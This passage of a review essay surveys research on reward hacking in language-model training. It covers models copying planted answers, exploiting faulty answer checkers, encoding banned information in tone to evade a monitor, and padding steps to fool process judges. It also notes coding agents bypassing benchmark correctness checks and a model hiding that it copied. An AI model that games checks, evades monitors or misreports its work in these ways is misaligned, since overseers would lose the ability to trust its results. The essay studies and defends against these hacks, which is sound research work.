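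Outside mathematics, it can be harder to decide whether a step is correct. *PRO-Step* notes, for instance, that when a model searches documents to answer a question, a judge has to check both the logic of each step and whether the retrieved passages support it. Fan and colleagues also trained judges on the work of AI agents that use tools. The judges' ability to find the first error improved by only 2.5 to 5.4 points, perhaps because an agent can fail by leaving something out, without taking a clearly wrong step.

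### What a step label tells the learner

A verdict on the answer carries one bit of information, and a step label carries only a little more. For a ten-step solution, the location of the first error, or the fact that there is none, carries at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits. It does not show what the correct step would be.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, found that leading language models struggled to locate mistakes even in clear-cut cases, but performed better on all five reasoning tasks when told where the mistake was. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble locating errors even when they could consult the reference solution. Fan and colleagues' results show how much small models have since improved at locating errors.

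Tyen and colleagues told the model where the error was while it was solving the problem, much as a teacher might say "line 2 is wrong". The model could use this information at once. In ordinary training with process rewards, the label only makes the faulty step less likely in future attempts.

In the algebra example, a student who forgot to multiply the 4 may need only the label, but one who believes that the 3 applies only to the x may replace 3x − 4 = 18 with another wrong line, such as 3x + 4 = 18. The hint "the 3 multiplies everything in the bracket" addresses that belief and still leaves the student to write the line and solve for x. A model is in the same position when it almost never writes the correct step. Lowering the probability of one wrong step then mostly makes other wrong steps more likely, whereas a hint can make the correct step likely enough for the model to find it and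 be rewarded.

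## Experiments on reward hacking

Withholding answers prevents a model from copying them, which is one form of reward hacking, but the model can still exploit mistakes in the program that checks its answers. Judging the model's steps is a separate remedy, meant to stop it from earning reward with faulty reasoning. This fails if the model learns to exploit the judge, or to use an early step to make later rewards easier to earn.

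### Planted answers

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) planted the correct answers to about 24,400 mathematics problems in training prompts. They put each answer at the start of the question, where it looked like a problem number. The algebra example would become "10. Solve 3(x − 4) = 18." They instructed the model to solve the question itself without cheating, but based the reward only on the final answer.

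The counterfactual test replaces the planted answer with a wrong one. If the prompt begins with "7.", a model that solves the equation still answers 10, while a model that copies answers 7. This test is stricter than deleting the number, because a model that can solve the equation but usually copies would pass if the number were deleted.

A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters learned to copy the planted answer, and it failed when the researchers removed or replaced that answer. Models given the answer in the NuRL experiments failed similarly. The copying was often hard to spot in the written reasoning. In one problem, a knight on a chessboard earns carrots and pays rent, and the planted answer was 0. The model calculated a profit of 2 carrots, then concluded that the answer was 0 because the rent always exceeds the earnings.

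Making the answer harder to extract delayed the copying but didn't prevent it. In one version, the prompt contained a short calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. When the prompt contained the plain answer, a model with 7 billion parameters needed only a few training steps to reach nearly full reward. It needed more steps as the calculations got longer, but its reward eventually came close to the maximum in every version.

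In another experiment, the prompts contained no answers, but the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. Models learned to work through a problem and then add a minus sign. One worked out that n = 22 and answered −22. The models learned to hack this reward because the checker was faulty, even though the reward revealed nothing about the solution.

### Answers that a model settles on early

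A developer can run a counterfactual test only after finding the loophole. Wang and colleagues therefore developed TRACE, which looks for signs that a model had its answer too early in its reasoning. TRACE cuts off the reasoning at several points, makes the model answer immediately and measures the average reward. In an invented example, a model that works out the answer might succeed 0%, 20%, 60% and 100% of the time after each quarter of its reasoning, an average of 45%. A model that has read the answer could succeed 100% of the time at every point.

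The researchers compared TRACE with a monitor, a larger language model that read the reasoning and looked for cheating. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the hacks and raises few false alarms. In one mathematics test, TRACE scored close to 1, the maximum, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1.

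*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's commitment to an answer without checking whether the answer is correct. After each step, the method measures how strongly the model's predictions concentrate on a few possible answers. Confidence rose gradually when a model reasoned its way to an answer, but was usually high early on when it used a shortcut. The table gives F1 scores in mathematics for a 3-billion-parameter model.

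| Shortcut | Monitor reads the reasoning | TRACE | Early confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt says a Stanford professor favours the answer | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| The answer looks like a problem number | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| The checker also accepts multiples of 5 | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |

The new method and TRACE detected the two shortcuts that the model had learned in training equally well, but the new method took about a tenth of the time. It had a clearer advantage on the professor's opinion, which was present only when the model was answering.

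For the two kinds of hint, a response counted as a shortcut if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it. This test can mislabel genuine successes when the model is unreliable. If a model solves a problem half the time without using the hint, a single retry without the hint will fail half the time, and the genuine success will be labelled a shortcut.

Wang and colleagues expect that penalising early commitment during training would teach models to hide the shortcut until the end of their reasoning, although they haven't tested this.

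### Shortcuts in released models

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in leading models already in use. An automatic judge decided whether each solution contained a valid derivation or relied on guessing, incomplete enumeration or numerical search. It classed 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers as shortcuts, depending on the model. The share rose with difficulty, from 2.2% on ordinary mathematics problems to 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects.

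Ren and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because their judge flagged only 61% of the solutions that experts had labelled as shortcuts. But about a third of the judge's flags must have been wrong, since it flagged 32.4% of the solutions in that comparison and the experts flagged 35.2%.

Some of the classifications are also debatable. One problem gives a 32-digit number that is the product of six consecutive primes and asks for the primes. A model estimated their size from the sixth root and tested nearby numbers until the product matched. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because it avoids the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves the answer is right.

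An instruction to avoid shortcuts and abstain if necessary lowered one model's accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems from 50.6% to 37.3%. Of the 13.3 points lost, 7.3 came from fewer shortcuts and 6.0 from fewer valid solutions. The study didn't train any models, so it doesn't show that rewards for final answers taught models to take shortcuts.

AI agents have also taken shortcuts when writing code. Wang and colleagues mention that agents such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 found solutions to SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, by looking ahead at later changes to the code. They also describe a system from Sakana AI meant to speed up programs for graphics chips. It achieved a 100-fold speedup by exploiting the evaluation code to bypass the correctness check.

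### Optimising one step at a time

On a task with several steps, a model can use an early step to make a later reward easier to earn. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking. They define it as involving at least two steps that are jointly necessary for the high reward but not individually sufficient. Their method aims to remove the incentive for such hacks even if nobody can recognise them.

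Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action according to all the rewards that follow it. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, considers only the current step i:

- ordinary reinforcement learning maximises rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T
- MONA maximises rᵢ + aᵢ

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward, and aᵢ is an overseer's approval, a prediction of how useful the step will be later. The overseer gives this approval without seeing what the step leads to. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful.

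In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the task well. The reward for the code was mainly the share of these tests it passed. For example, if the task was to decide whether a triangle is isosceles, the model could write ten correct tests that all use isosceles triangles, then submit code that always returns "True".

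The reward for the tests had a weight of 0.1. Suppose the model's code would pass half of a thorough set of tests and all of a trivial set, and that both sets get full marks for correctness. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the thorough set earns a total of 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 and the trivial set earns 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so training reinforces writing trivial tests. Under MONA, the update to the first step uses only the reward for the tests, which is 0.1 for both sets, so neither has an advantage. Whether the model writes thorough tests then depends on its existing habits or on an overseer who values thoroughness.

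Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA. The models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote trivial tests and earned more reward than the MONA models, but their code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

The second experiment simulated loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. By design, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

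With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model encoded the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary described a very low ratio of debt to income. For an otherwise identical English teacher, it warned that the expenses left very little disposable income. When the researchers changed the nationality in the applications, the model's reward fell sharply. With MONA, the change made no difference, and the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

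In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them. The model still encoded the information in the same way, so the penalty had not taught it to do this. They suspect that the original model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a small grid on which an agent was meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in both boxes and score twice. Agents that optimised only one step at a time pushed in one box as intended, while agents with a longer horizon learned to block the camera.

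Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same per-step rewards in these comparisons, so judging steps was not enough to prevent hacking. The improvement came from stopping later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps. The researchers also tried a fourth environment, in which agents could collude in auctions. Ordinary reinforcement learning never produced stable collusion there, so they couldn't test whether MONA would prevent it.

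### What MONA doesn't prevent and what it costs

MONA still reinforces any single step that earns more reward than it should. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises the expected tests and returns stored answers, and MONA offers no protection against this because it takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

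The protection also disappears if approval depends on outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the result determined the approval the summary received. The model being trained again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this influenced the frozen model's decision. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out step scores based on observed results. This excludes many automatic labels for process reward models, including Math-Shepherd's.

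MONA's main drawback, which critics of process supervision also point out, is that a model can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise. The size of this drawback depends on the overseer. If approval equals the future reward that a given expert would obtain, a perfectly optimised MONA agent gets at least as much reward as the expert, so it is optimal if the expert is. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think developers can usually still detect and correct reward hacking.

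In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked data that Farquhar and colleagues had released from neural-network agents. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, these rates were 0% and 99.9%. Heath didn't repeat the training behind these figures, so they aren't an independent replication.

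Heath also replaced the ideal overseer with two small classifiers that estimated the chances of intended and hacked behaviour. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may have learned too little to find the hack. One of the classifiers had also learned to recognise the hack, which MONA isn't supposed to require.

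### How models exploit a learned judge of steps

MONA needs an overseer that is hard to fool within a single step, but process reward models often don't meet this standard. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports on models trained only on scores from process reward models. Their scores became nearly perfect while their accuracy stagnated, and about 43% of the reward gain came from changes in style. The attacks also included 100-token strings that raised the scores of flawed reasoning above 0.9.

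In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe the same failure with two kinds of step judge. Rewards climbed quickly while accuracy fell, and the model's answers became long and extremely repetitive. If a model's reward is the sum of its step scores and every harmless line scores 0.9, a ten-line answer gets a higher reward than a three-line one.

Averaging the step scores doesn't solve this. If two of three steps are correct, the average is 0.67, and adding seven trivial correct lines raises it to 0.9. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models kept adding steps when the average step score counted for 40% of the reward and an overall verdict for 60%. Without strict rules on format, they appended extra solutions. Under another scoring rule, they presented the whole solution as a single step, perhaps because this gave the judge fewer places to find fault.

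### Tying step rewards to the answer

To prevent padding, Zhang, Shan and colleagues developed Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM). Their judge estimates hₜ, the probability that step t makes the first fatal mistake, given that all earlier steps were sound. The reward for the step is

rₜ = log(1 − hₜ)

The rewards then add up to the logarithm of the estimated chance that the whole solution is correct:

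r₁ + … + r_T = log[(1 − h₁) · (1 − h₂) · … · (1 − h_T)]

Lightman and colleagues ranked whole solutions by a similar product. No step can score above 0, so adding harmless lines can't raise the total. The judge learned its estimates from solutions labeled by whether the final answer was correct and, if it wasn't, which step went wrong first.

The researchers used these rewards to train a Qwen2.5-Math model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, with and without a program that also checked answers during training. PURE is an earlier method that scores a solution by its worst step.

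| Step rewards | Without answer checks | With answer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process reward model | 36.9 | – |
| PURE | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| CRM | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| None | – | 43.7 |

Answer checks added 4.5 points for PURE and 1.1 for CRM, so CRM depended less on them. CRM without answer checks beat answer checks alone by 4.9 points, but nearly half of this lead came from four more correct answers on AIME 2024.

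Zhang, Shan and colleagues derive their rewards from potential-based shaping, but its guarantee requires every finished attempt to end with the same potential. In CRM, the final potential is the judge's estimate of whether the solution is correct. Without answer checks, a model could still increase its reward by writing a wrong solution that the judge rates as correct. Their experiments with CRM showed no sign of this, but a model with more training might find such solutions.

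A stricter option is to count step scores only when a program confirms the final answer, so that a convincing solution with a wrong answer gets no reward. However, the model then gets no guidance when every attempt fails, which is when *VeriGate* uses step scores.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, rate outcome rewards as the hardest to hack because these rewards are based on comparison with a known answer. They argue that step scores are noisier, which lets a model raise its reward with long but empty steps. As evidence, they report that the standard deviation of token length in PRM800K is 71.7 for steps and 50.6 for whole solutions. This is weak support, because variation in length doesn't show that longer steps score higher.

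Their ranking also assumes that the check is sound. They rate rule-based rewards as the easiest to exploit if the rules are wrong, and a program that compares answers gives a rule-based reward. The models that learned to add a minus sign exploited a mistake in such a rule.

Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping outcomes out of step rewards, while Zhang, Shan and colleagues reduced hacking by linking step rewards to outcomes. These results are compatible because a different part of the reward was unreliable in each case. In the mathematics experiments, the answers were easy to check, but the model could fool the step judges. In the MONA experiments, the model could influence the measured outcome, for example by writing its own tests. Linking step rewards to an outcome therefore helps only if the model can't manipulate how the developer measures that outcome.

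### Gaming a tutor and hacking a reward

Students who game a tutoring system and models that hack a reward both get credit without doing the work, but they come to do so in different ways.

| | Student gaming a tutor | Model hacking a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the shortcut | the student, often deliberately | the model happens on it in some attempts, and training reinforces it |
| What earns the reward | a correct entry, which may count towards a grade | any output that the checker or judge scores highly |
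| What the learner loses | practice on steps it may need most | the chance to learn the task |

A model can learn to hack its reward without aiming for it, because training reinforces any attempt that scores well. This may be why instructions had so little effect on the models. Students in one laboratory stopped gaming the system when a researcher asked them to, according to Baker. Wang and colleagues told their models not to cheat and, in programming tasks, to admit any use of the planted solution, but the models still learned to copy. In one published example, a model copies a program without admitting it.

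The harm from gaming is also easier to establish for models than for students. The trial by Vanacore and colleagues suggests that students who game are at a disadvantage mostly because of their other characteristics. Researchers can train the same model with and without a loophole and attribute the difference between the two versions to the loophole.

Adding safeguards can make both gaming by students and reward hacking by AI models harder to detect. Baker and colleagues warned that obstacles to gaming might start an arms race with students. Farquhar and colleagues compared training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the hacks that survive are those the monitor misses.

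### Letting a model ask for help

Students usually decide when to request a hint, but in NuRL, Scaf-GRPO and HiLL the training software decides for the model. A model that could request help would face much the same choice as a student, and the developer would need to set a penalty for each kind of help.

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for solving a problem unaided, and can reveal the answer for a penalty of c. Copying the answer always succeeds, so it earns 1 − c. A model that maximises its reward will reveal the answer whenever its own chance of success is below 1 − c. With c = 0.3, it would do so on every problem it solves less than 70% of the time, including many it could have learned from.

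A model can be led to request a hint instead of the answer if the hint carries a smaller penalty. If a conceptual hint with no penalty raises the model's chance of success from 10% to 60%, the hint gives a higher expected reward than the answer whenever c is above 0.4. Andes similarly deducts points from students only for bottom-out hints. But if hints carry no penalty, a model has reason to request them on every problem. In NuRL, giving hints on every problem lowered a model's unaided accuracy by more than three points. A small penalty for ordinary hints might therefore suit a model, although VanLehn and colleagues avoided one for students because it would discourage them from asking.
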